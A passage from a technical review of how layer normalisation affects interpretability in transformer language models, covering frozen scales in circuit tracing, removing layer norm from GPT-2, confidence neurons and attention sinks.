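They checked a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest direct logit attribution. The layer norm scale fell on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

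Pythia models run the attention and feed-forward sublayers of each layer in parallel, so only the final layer norm comes after a last-layer head. Any self-repair when such a head is ablated must therefore come from a change in the layer norm's scale. For one such head, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head's direct logit attribution was positive.

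The scale's overall importance is harder to determine. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair, but this figure comes from a slightly different measurement, the scale's contribution as a share of the head's DLA, again on the top 2 per cent of tokens. Because the raw shares were erratic, with some averages in the thousands of per cent, Rushing and Nanda clipped each share to between 0 and 100 per cent.

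This clipping can produce a positive average from pure noise. Shares of −200 and 200 per cent average zero, but after clipping they average 50 per cent. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30 per cent as a rough indication. The evidence that the scale contributes to self-repair is much stronger than the evidence for how much it contributes.

Later heads and neurons supply the rest. For example, some neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less of it when that output disappears.

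Self-repair can make an important head look unimportant when it is ablated. To limit the self-repair that comes from the layer norm scale, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the scale during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the residual stream's length the most. Freezing the scale makes the head's own contribution easier to see, but the result no longer matches what the model would do without the head.

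### What a frozen scale leaves out

Freezing layer norm's standard deviation at the value recorded on an input is exact when the aim is only to divide up what the model computed on that input. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* to study a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. They broke each layer's output into sparse features, which are directions that are active on only a few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. One feature, for instance, is active when the current move is on a particular square. With the standard deviation frozen, they could trace a feature back to earlier features without changing the model's results.

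Using those contributions to predict the effect of a change is an approximation. It works well if the change hardly affects the stream's length, but it misses anything that acts through the length, like component b in the example. Nanda therefore calls freezing principled if the model does not use layer norm for meaningful computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. A later section describes neurons in GPT-2 that adjust the model's confidence by changing the stream's length.

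Freezing can also mean using one average scale for all tokens, which is much more drastic. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that GPT-2's scales vary little between tokens, apart from the first token and the markers that separate texts. Even so, replacing all the scales with averages at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair. The loss either stayed above 20 or stopped being a valid number.

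A more gradual replacement with fine-tuning succeeded, and Heimersheim concludes that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behaviour. The result supports this only indirectly. It shows that a language model can work without per-token scales, but the failure without fine-tuning shows that the original weights depend on them. Recording the scale for each token preserves the differences that GPT-2 needs but doesn't explain which components produced them.

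### Frozen scales in circuit tracing

Freezing is now a routine part of circuit tracing, which maps how sparse features lead to a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce a layer's output using few active features.

For a given prompt, they then fixed the attention weights and layer-norm scales at their recorded values and added constants to correct the transcoders' errors. This made the input to each feature an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. They drew these contributions as the edges of a graph.

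On that prompt, the modified model has exactly the same outputs as the original. It is constructed to match, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the original model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, since two functions can agree there and diverge further away. They therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph. The effects mostly matched in broad terms, with some deviations. Because the graphs also depend on transcoders and fixed attention weights, these tests cannot show how much error comes from the frozen scale.

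Researchers have since used the same approach in many kinds of model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) both use the Circuit-Tracer software library and treat the normalisation terms as constants. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for a version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to models that generate images by gradually removing noise, but it recomputes the mean and freezes only the division. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also approximates layer norm as a linear rescaling in its derivation.

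All of these graphs lack edges for influence through the scale, so they do not show when a feature lengthens the residual stream vector and so weakens the effect of every other feature. The edge weights also include the scales recorded on a particular prompt, so the same two features can have a stronger or weaker connection on another prompt even if every other quantity is unchanged.

Researchers could measure the error from this approximation by making the same change to a feature twice, once with the scale frozen and once with it recomputed. The difference between the two results would be the influence that the graph omits.

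### Toy models without layer norm

Researchers who train their own small models can avoid the problem by leaving layer norm out. Baroni and colleagues cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as an example of this, but according to its appendix, Elhage and colleagues studied models that apply layer norm every time a layer reads from the residual stream. They left it out only when analysing the models.

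A better example is the one-layer transformer without layer norm that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). TinyModel, a small model trained on children's stories, and Qi and Zhong's sorting model also lack layer norm.

In models without layer norm, direct logit attribution (DLA) equals the direct effect. Attribution patching can still be wrong, because the softmax is nonlinear, as are the neurons in models with feed-forward layers.

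Circuits in models without layer norm may differ from those in ordinary models, because these models have to learn their task without the computations that normalisation provides. Their heads may develop differently, as they did in the sorting experiments. Researchers therefore still need to test whether a circuit found in such a model also appears in models with layer norm.

Another limitation is that, according to Heimersheim, the only language models without layer norm were tiny ones such as TinyModel until he removed it from GPT-2 Small.

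## Removing layer norm from trained language models

Heimersheim guessed that a trained model has adapted to layer norm but doesn't use it to compute anything essential. If so, the model should be able to work without it after further training. He tried this on GPT-2 Small, already a standard test model in interpretability research.

### The first removal

Heimersheim replaced each scale with a constant, its average over 16 samples of OpenWebText, and continued training on that data set. Replacing every scale at once broke the model, so he replaced them in stages and let the loss recover after each one.

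An attention layer computes its queries, keys and values from the output of the layer norm before it. He split this layer norm into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because the values were more sensitive to the change. He also used a second, larger constant for the first token and for the markers that separate texts, since both have unusually large scales. He removed these exceptions near the end of training.

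The best of Heimersheim's five schedules took 1,200 steps of about 490,000 tokens each. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a control that he fine-tuned in the same way but with its layer norms intact. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the loss was 2.900 without layer norm and 2.850 with it. He estimates from published scaling laws that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

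The original GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.095 on OpenWebText, higher than either fine-tuned model's, because it had no extra training on that data set. Comparing the LN-free model with the original would therefore have hidden how much removing layer norm increased the loss.

Removing layer norms too quickly did lasting damage. A schedule that disabled large groups together ended at a loss of 3.130. Spreading the removals out as widely as possible avoided large spikes in the loss, but the final loss of 3.006 was no better than that of the best schedule. Heimersheim's forum post about the same work, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, also describes a run that removed the final layer norm first and had a loss of 3.138 after 400 steps. That run skipped the usual initial fine-tuning, so the order of removal may not be the only cause of the high loss.

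The finished model can still run in ordinary GPT-2 software. Heimersheim folds the learned gains of the internal norms into the weights, then sets ε to 10¹² and the gains left in the norms to 10⁶. For every token, the software then divides by almost exactly a million and multiplies by a million, so the two operations cancel.

### A procedure for larger models

Heimersheim's method also worked on GPT-2 Medium, but gradients exploded when Baroni and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Large and XL. Their revised procedure still swaps each layer norm for a version with a constant scale, which they call FakeLN:

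FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ̄ + β

Here σ̄ is an average scale that no longer depends on the token. With σ̄ = 2.5, a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, FakeLN turns the vector (5, 3, 1, −1) into (1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2), and doubling the input now doubles the output.

Baroni and colleagues make the replacements in this order:

1. Fine-tune the model normally for 20 to 50 steps.
2. Replace the layer norms before the feed-forward layers, from the first layer to the last.
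3. Replace those that supply the queries and keys, in the same order.
4. Replace those that supply the values.
5. Replace the final layer norm, then continue fine-tuning.

GPT-2 Small needs 37 replacements, counting the two attention copies separately. They run from step 20 to step 104 of 300, two or three steps apart. GPT-2 XL needs 145, between steps 50 and 722 of 800.

One of the two changes that made the larger models manageable was to the way σ̄ is calculated. Heimersheim had measured his constants in advance, but scales drift as the weights change, so a constant could be out of date by the time it was used. Baroni and colleagues recompute the average for every batch and freeze it only at the moment of replacement. For Large and XL, they use a moving average over recent batches, because the small batches that fit into memory gave unreliable estimates.

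The second change is an auxiliary loss, which they add to the prediction loss:

L_aux = λ · E[ (σ − σ̂)² ]

In this formula, σ is a token's scale at the final layer norm, and σ̂ is the average scale in the batch, excluding first tokens and text separators. The penalty still applies to these excluded tokens, so it pulls their large scales towards the average, and a single constant then fits all tokens better. Baroni and colleagues apply the penalty only at the final layer norm, since every residual stream passes through it.

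### Where training becomes unstable

The loss had its largest spikes when Baroni and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer norms, which they did first, but the model usually recovered. Gradients exploded most often while they were replacing the value layer norms, and some runs never recovered. Some failures built up over several steps as the gradients grew, and others happened in a single step. Baroni and colleagues suspect that both kinds came from a mismatch between the frozen constant and the actual scales.

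In some runs, all the feed-forward layer norms could be replaced at once, or all those for queries and keys. Only the value layer norms always needed gaps between replacements.

A likely reason is that errors in the values spread to later tokens. Suppose most tokens have a scale of 3 but the first token has a scale of 30. With a constant of 3, the first token's value vector is ten times as long as under layer norm, and every later token that attends to it receives the enlarged vector. An oversized query or key can distort the attention weights, but these still add to one. An error in a feed-forward layer's input initially affects only one token's stream. This explanation also fits Heimersheim's experience that only the value path needed a special constant for the text separators.

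Baroni and colleagues found a bug in how the earlier method treated the first token. Fixing it made the replacements smoother, but the final step, removing the exceptions for unusual tokens, then nearly always ruined the model. The published procedure uses one constant for all tokens.

### What removal costs

The controls in this table had the same number of fine-tuning steps and the same learning-rate schedule as the LN-free models, but kept their layer norms and had no auxiliary loss. The first four numeric columns are for OpenWebText. The last is the gap between the LN-free model and the control on a filtered version of The Pile, described below.

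| GPT-2 size | Original | Control | LN-free | Gap | Gap on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The gap for GPT-2 Small is modest but not negligible, at about a quarter of the difference between the Small and Medium controls. The gap is smaller for the larger models. On the filtered Pile, however, the original models did better than their fine-tuned controls, and the LN-free models are worse than the originals by 0.025 to 0.096.

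Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed roughly constant. They suggest that layer norm gives a small benefit that further training cannot replace. The removal procedure itself could also cause the gap, as could the loss of neurons that regulate confidence through the final layer norm (covered in the next section). The auxiliary loss may contribute too, because it rewards equal scales whether or not they help prediction. A control with both layer norm and the auxiliary loss would show how much the auxiliary loss contributes.

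Heimersheim's longer run on GPT-2 Small had a gap of 0.034 on OpenWebText, half of what Baroni and colleagues found. On The Pile, Heimersheim's gap was larger, at 0.050 compared with 0.034. The two studies differ in schedule and test data, but the size of the gap seems to depend partly on how the layer norms are removed.

Removing layer norm takes little compute at these sizes. It took 1.5 GPU hours for Small and 26 for XL, compared with 1 and 14 for the controls. Fine-tuning steps rose from 300 to 800 while the parameter count grew about twelvefold. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows more slowly than the model, although they say they have too few measurements to be confident of a scaling law.

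### A mean loss of 130

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without layer norm has a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.47 for its control. However, its median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and 99.9 per cent of its losses are in a similar range to the original's.

Three of the 10,000 test sequences cause nearly all of the difference. A mean loss of 130 over 10.2 million tokens is a total of about 1.3 billion, so these three sequences must average several hundred thousand per token. One of them is program code. Its first abnormal loss, 51, comes at a tab after a line break. Later the loss jumps from 11 to about 600,000 between one token and the next and stays in the thousands or higher for the tokens that follow.

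When the highest logit exceeds the correct token's logit by a large amount, the loss is roughly equal to that amount, so a loss of 600,000 means a gap of about 600,000 between the two. A final layer norm limits how large the logits can get for any given set of weights, however long the residual stream vector becomes, but FakeLN does not.

The fine-tuned model has trouble with tokens or combinations of tokens that OpenWebText lacks. Baroni and colleagues built the filtered Pile by dropping every sequence that contains a token found in The Pile but not in OpenWebText, such as tabs and certain control characters. The model never had to adapt to these tokens without layer norm.

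The smaller models have a milder form of the same problem. On the unfiltered Pile, the loss gap between the LN-free model and its control grows from 0.034 for Small to 0.083 for Medium and 0.127 for Large, whereas on OpenWebText it shrinks as the models get larger. Average loss on familiar text is therefore a poor guide to how an LN-free model behaves on unusual input, and researchers studying code or heavily formatted text should first check the loss on their own prompts.

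### A narrower claim

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that layer norm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, in a workshop version, they had softened this to say that layer norm is not essential for comparable language modelling performance at inference, when a trained model is in use. The version for the ICLR conference in April 2026, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to the models they tested.

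The abstract reports the same main results as before, including the loss increase of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL and the interpretability findings. The conference slides by Baroni and colleagues also mention an evaluation on standard benchmarks. The slides list three open questions: why LN-free models are overconfident, what causes the instability, and whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL.

The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since GPT-2's original weights do depend on their per-token scales.

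### Fading every layer norm at once

Heimersheim suggested that turning layer norms off gradually might reduce the spikes. Kanavalau and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with a version of TaperNorm that also subtracts the mean. One shared gate gradually turns off all the layer norms together, over steps 25 to 100 for GPT-2 Small and 50 to 700 for GPT-2 XL. They reused the fine-tuning settings and number of steps from Baroni and colleagues.

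The table compares the two kinds of LN-free model. "Staged" is the one-at-a-time procedure and "faded" is the shared gate.

| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText: control | Staged | Faded | The Pile: control | Staged | Faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.625 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.654 |
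| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.650 |

Neither method is consistently better on OpenWebText. On The Pile, fading gives a lower loss at every model size, and GPT-2 XL no longer fails catastrophically. Its loss is still 0.18 higher than its control's on The Pile, compared with 0.02 higher on the filtered version, so unusual tokens remain harder for it.

These results show that layer norms don't have to be removed one by one. It is less clear why the faded XL model avoids the extreme losses, because the methods differ in several ways. Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss only makes the scales equal, so it would still be zero if every scale doubled. Kanavalau and colleagues instead pull the scales towards a fixed target, and their constants give more weight to long vectors. In the earlier example, where half the tokens have scale 1 and half have scale 3, FakeLN would divide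 by the average scale of 2, multiplying each centred vector by 0.5. TaperNorm would start with a multiplier of 0.4, which enlarges the long vectors less. Testing these differences separately on GPT-2 XL would show which of them matters.

Kanavalau and colleagues also trained versions that keep the final layer norm. For XL, this lowered the loss to 2.514 on OpenWebText and 2.530 on The Pile. For Large, it raised the loss on The Pile from 2.654 to 2.786, so it doesn't reliably lower the loss. Keeping the final layer norm also leaves DLA inexact.

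### A circuit that a solver can check

Removing layer norm also makes it easier to prove facts about a circuit. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an SMT solver, a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To check a circuit, a researcher uses the solver to search for an input on which the circuit gives the wrong answer. If there is none in a stated set of inputs, the circuit is correct on that set.

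These solvers work well with linear inequalities and with functions made of straight pieces. Layer norm adds a square root and a division. Suppose a later layer tests whether w · LN(x) is greater than 1. With gain one, bias zero and x̃ for the centred vector, the solver has to handle

w · x̃ > √( (1/d) Σ x̃ᵢ² + ε )

With a constant scale, the right-hand side is just a number and the condition is linear.

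Somani's model is about the size of GPT-2 Small. To suit the solver, it replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives some tokens an attention weight of exactly zero. For the same reason, its activation function consists of two linear pieces. Somani trained the model with layer norm, then replaced its 25 layer norms one at a time over 5,000 further steps. The loss on OpenWebText rose from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

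This removal can't be compared fairly with those from GPT-2, because the LN-free model was trained on 1.3 billion extra tokens and there was no control with the same extra training and its layer norms intact. Performance appears to suffer less than it did in GPT-2, but the extra training could be hiding some of the damage. Somani similarly notes that the additional steps may explain the model's better score on Wikipedia text.

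The alternative was BandNorm, a replacement for layer norm that Somani designed to be piecewise linear. It centres the vector, separates the positive and negative entries, and keeps the total size of each group within set limits. It was the best of the replacements Somani trained from scratch, but its loss was 3.318, compared with 3.134 for a model with layer norm.

BandNorm also made proofs more often inconclusive. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani tested whether small changes to the final residual stream could alter the answer. The proof method only works within one straight piece of BandNorm, so it returns "unknown" if a change could cross to another piece. In one trained model, this happened for half of the inputs even when no entry could change by more than 0.001. A similar model without normalisation passed at every size of change tested, up to 0.01.

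Without a final layer norm, one formula is enough to check whether a small change to the final residual stream could make a competing token overtake the correct one. Let u and v be the unembedding rows of the correct token and the competitor. If each entry of the stream changes by at most ε (here the size of the change, not layer norm's constant), the correct token's logit lead shrinks by at most ε Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|. With a lead of 0.7 and a sum of 3.5, the correct token stays ahead of this competitor for changes smaller than 0.2.

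In the larger model, Somani verified a circuit that picks the right closing quotation mark, single or double. The circuit gives the correct answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and changing each entry of its final stream by up to 0.01 cannot alter that answer.

Removing layer norm was not enough to produce the verified circuit. Attention still multiplies queries by keys, and Somani's searches for a small circuit that was right on every new prompt failed. Somani therefore replaced the learned pattern of an attention head in the verified circuit with a short symbolic program. The proof applies to this rebuilt model and the listed prompts, and doesn't describe how the original model closes quotations. Before any replacement, the LN-free model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when Somani switched off the two heads selected for the task, so it has another way of doing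 the task.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model from which anyone has removed every layer norm in this way. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to the Pythia models but ran out of time. In their 2026 slides, they ask whether removal generalises "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", so they may since have had some success with Pythia.

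*LENS* (2026) replaced both layer norm and softmax with learnable substitutes in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters. After two epochs of retraining on 624,000 text samples, the model was much worse at modelling language than the original. This is little evidence about the effect of removing layer norm alone, because softmax was replaced at the same time and the substitutes were not constant scales.

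RMSNorm itself should not be an obstacle, since Kanavalau and colleagues faded it out of their TinyStories models. Model size is a greater concern, because the original procedure stopped working between GPT-2 Medium and Large, and the revised one needed much more tuning on the larger models. Kanavalau and colleagues also say they haven't tested their method on the extreme activations found in large modern models. A constant scale would pass these activations on at full size. Models with QK-norm or peri-LN have extra normalisation layers that the GPT-2 procedures do not cover.

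### Whether an LN-free model can stand in for the original

Fine-tuning can turn GPT-2 into a model that predicts almost as well without layer norm's per-token scales. This doesn't show that the original model made no use of those scales, because fine-tuning may have changed the circuits that used them.

The LN-free model is likely to resemble the original in many ways. The fine-tuning used at most about 1 per cent as much data as the original training, and patching on the IOI prompts gave very similar results across layers in the original, the control and the LN-free model. The patching evidence is coarse and comes from a single task, and the same layers and positions could matter in two models that use different heads.

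LN-free models are clearly more overconfident than the originals, and their first token no longer has an unusually long vector. Heimersheim expected the internal mechanisms to differ somewhat and did not consider this a serious problem. He wanted a model nearly as good as GPT-2 but easier to interpret, reasoning that researchers study GPT-2 mainly to learn how language models work in general. For that purpose, the LN-free model only has to be a capable language model, which it is apart from its failures on unusual text.

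A claim about the original GPT-2 needs more evidence than a circuit found in the LN-free model. A researcher can ablate or patch the same components in the original and check whether the effects match. If they don't, a difference that also appears in the control probably comes from fine-tuning, while one that appears only in the LN-free model is more likely due to the removal of layer norm or the auxiliary loss.

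A reader of Heimersheim's post suggested training the model without layer norm to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than only to predict the one that came next in the text. This could bring the two models' predictions closer together, including their confidence. It would not guarantee that the models use the same circuits, because different internal computations can produce the same probabilities.

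## Neurons and token representations that depend on layer norm

When Baroni and colleagues removed layer norm from GPT-2, the model became overconfident and its first token lost its unusually long vector. In the original model, both confidence and the long vector depend on each token having its own scale. A few neurons use the scale to adjust confidence, and the first token's vector can grow very long because every layer divides by its length before using it. In Anthropic's SoLU models, which were designed to be easier to interpret, an extra layer norm probably preserved some features while hiding them.

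### Confidence neurons

In GPT-2's last feed-forward layer, a few neurons have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. This is odd, because weight decay should shrink large weights that don't help prediction. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these neurons act through the final layer norm. They change how certain the prediction is, so researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons. (Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution and is highest when all tokens are equally likely.)

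Suppose the final residual stream, after centring, has length 4 and would give three tokens the logits 3, 1 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The length becomes 5, so layer norm divides by a scale that is a quarter larger, and the logits shrink to 2.4, 0.8 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.77 and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.68, but the ranking stays the same.

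A short addition at right angles would barely change the scale, which may be why confidence neurons have such large weights.

The mechanism also requires directions that have almost no effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could use every direction. Yet Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions that it barely uses, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Training has left the model slightly less able to distinguish tokens than it could be, but with a way to control confidence.

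To test the role of the scale, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final scale recomputed and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed substantially, and for some of these, fixing the scale removed all but a small fraction of the effect. DLA also fixes the scale, so it would make these neurons look unimportant, just as it attributed no effect to component b in the two-component example.

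Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism needs the division but not the centring.

Lower confidence reduces the loss only when the model's top choice is wrong, so these neurons are useful if they are most active when a mistake is likely. In one case study, they lowered the model's confidence while it continued a repeated passage. A model that detects a repeat can assign a very high probability to one next token, which produces a high loss if the text then departs from the earlier version.

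### What happens to them without layer norm

Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. This raised the loss for all three neurons in the original model but had no effect in the LN-free model.

This result follows almost directly from the design. When the scale is constant, a vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores cannot change the logits, whatever its length. The experiment mainly confirms that the neurons still write in those directions after fine-tuning.

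The LN-free model was also more certain of its predictions. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, which is roughly the difference between an even choice among 13 tokens and one among 17. The lower entropy reflects overconfidence rather than better predictions. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average entropy should match its loss, but the LN-free model's loss was higher than its entropy on both OpenWebText (2.76) and the filtered Pile (2.64). The original model's losses on the same datasets, 2.81 and 2.54, were both below its entropy.

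Baroni and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 70 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.10. The error was 0.034 for the LN-free model. For the original, the paper prints 0.0019 beside a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019. With that correction, the error grew by a factor of about 1.8, not 18. The abstract and slides for the 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, contain no calibration figure that could confirm this.

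The model probably became overconfident partly because its confidence neurons stopped working, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that to be the whole explanation. They suggest that attention and feed-forward layers may also handle uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

Ordinary fine-tuning further complicates the comparison, because averaging the same neurons had a much smaller effect in the control, which kept its layer norms, than in the original. The paper attributes this to the fine-tuning settings, while Baroni and colleagues say in their forum post that they have no good explanation. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of directions that have little or no effect on the unembedding's output in GPT-2 Small and Medium, but not in XL. The learning rate for the two smaller models was six times that of XL, which might explain why their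 unembeddings changed more.

The published entropy and calibration figures compare the LN-free model with the original, so they combine the effects of fine-tuning and removal. Measuring the control the same way would separate the two. Another test would use the versions of GPT-2 in which Kanavalau and colleagues removed every norm except the last. If confidence neurons are the main cause, those models should be better calibrated than fully LN-free ones.

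The neurons also matter less in larger versions of GPT-2. Averaging the top three had about a tenth as much effect in XL as in Small, and the neurons raised confidence in XL but lowered it in Small. The same mechanism can do both. If the stream already has a component of length 3 in an ignored direction and a neuron cancels it, the total length falls from 5 to 4 and every logit grows by a quarter. Stolfo and colleagues also found clear examples in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, so size alone doesn't make the neurons disappear.

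### The oversized first token

In the original GPT-2 Medium and the control, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at the third layer's attention. At its peak, the vector is nearly ten times as long as other tokens' vectors, and it shrinks again in the last few layers. In the LN-free model, the first token's vector length stays between about 300 and 500.

Researchers had linked this extra length to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy. It can put most of its attention on the first token, whose value vector is usually small, and so write very little to the residual stream.

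Most of the sinks remained after the long vector disappeared, though they should have disappeared too if they depended on it. The proportion of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the fall is probably real.

The auxiliary loss is a possible confound, because it penalises differences in scale between tokens and the first token differs most. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in the length of the first token's vector in runs without this loss, so the loss is not necessary for the change. The loss also acts only at the final layer norm, by which point the vector has mostly shrunk back in the original model. It may still have strengthened the change.

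A constant scale also creates pressure during training to shorten the first token's vector, because an oversized vector then reaches every sublayer at full size.

### Why a long vector can help create a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models use normalisation to turn long vectors into sinks. The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. One or two early feed-forward layers usually add them, and layers near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward sublayer in the second layer adds them and the one in the second-to-last layer removes them.

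The affected entries keep nearly the same ratio to one another from token to token. Consider two such tokens under RMSNorm with gain one:

| | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (2000, 1000, 5, −3) | (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) |
| Second token | (1000, 500, −2, 2) | (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) |

The small entries, which distinguish the tokens, almost vanish, so attention heads receive nearly the same vector in every text. A head can learn to match its queries to the resulting key, which makes that token a reliable place to put unused attention.

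The first token is well suited to this role because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is therefore one in every head, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

They then trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each with a different kind of normalisation. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

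| Normalisation | Perplexity | Attention-sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peri-LN | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Peri-LN, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Massive activations shrank greatly in all three alternatives, but sinks remained common and were most common with DyT. The DyT model still used the first token as a sink but distinguished it in some other way. The LN-free GPT-2 likewise kept most of its sinks after the first token's vector had shrunk. Normalisation makes a long vector a convenient way to mark a sink, but models can also mark sinks in other ways.

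Attention head size had a much larger effect on sinks. With 8 entries per head instead of 128, the sink ratio fell to 4.1 per cent. Sun and colleagues argue that a small head has too few entries to separate the sink's key from the other keys. However, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports both attention sinks and unusually large first-token states in transformers with only one to three layers, trained on a toy task.

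### Long vectors as a brake on gradients

A sink needs a recognisable direction, but once the extreme entries dominate, making them larger barely changes the normalised vector. This leaves it unclear why training makes them so large. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 per cent.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass. Let gᵢ be the gradient that reaches a head's output at token i, before multiplication by W_O. The gradient with respect to the value of token j is

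Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ gᵢ

A head that attends to a token sends gradient back to it in proportion to the attention weight. If 100 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.5 and their gradients are equal, the first token's value vector receives 50 times the gradient of any one of them. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient reaching the first token's normalised vector was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

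The derivative of RMSNorm then divides this gradient by the scale. If the first token's vector is 50 times as long as usual, the division cancels the 50-fold increase before the gradient returns to the residual stream. Massive activations could grow during training because they protect earlier layers from the large gradients that sinks create.

To test this, Chen and colleagues reduced the gradient through short value vectors, a change that mainly affects sinks. Their method, V-scale, multiplies a value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where C is learned. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale lowered the first token's median gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank substantially, but sinks remained strong.

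V-scale also shortens the values themselves, so they trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used the altered gradients but left the values unchanged in the forward pass. Massive activations again shrank while many sinks remained. This is good evidence that gradients help produce the massive activations, at least in small Llama-style models. It doesn't rule out the forward role that Sun and colleagues describe, because a long vector can both mark a sink and reduce its gradient.

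Both roles depend on dividing the token's vector by its own scale. In an LN-free model, lengthening the first token's vector no longer reduces its gradient or isolates a fixed direction, so it is not surprising that fine-tuning removed the extra length. But GPT-2 differs from these Llama-style models in several ways, and neither experiment directly tested GPT-2's fine-tuning.

### Large entries that shrink the rest

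Some large activations occur in nearly every token, always in the same few entries. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these entries residual sinks and argues that models use them to control the size of all the other entries. The proposed mechanism resembles that of a confidence neuron, but it can operate at any normalisation layer.

For example, RMSNorm divides the vector (0, 2, −2, 2) by 1.73, so its last three entries become 1.15, −1.15 and 1.15. If the first entry is 10 instead of 0, the divisor rises to 5.29 and the last three entries become 0.38, −0.38 and 0.38. A gain of 0.006 on the first entry reduces its output to 0.01. The large entry therefore shrinks the others to a third of their size while adding almost nothing to the output. Qiu and colleagues found gains about this small in trained models, where the average gain was about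 1.

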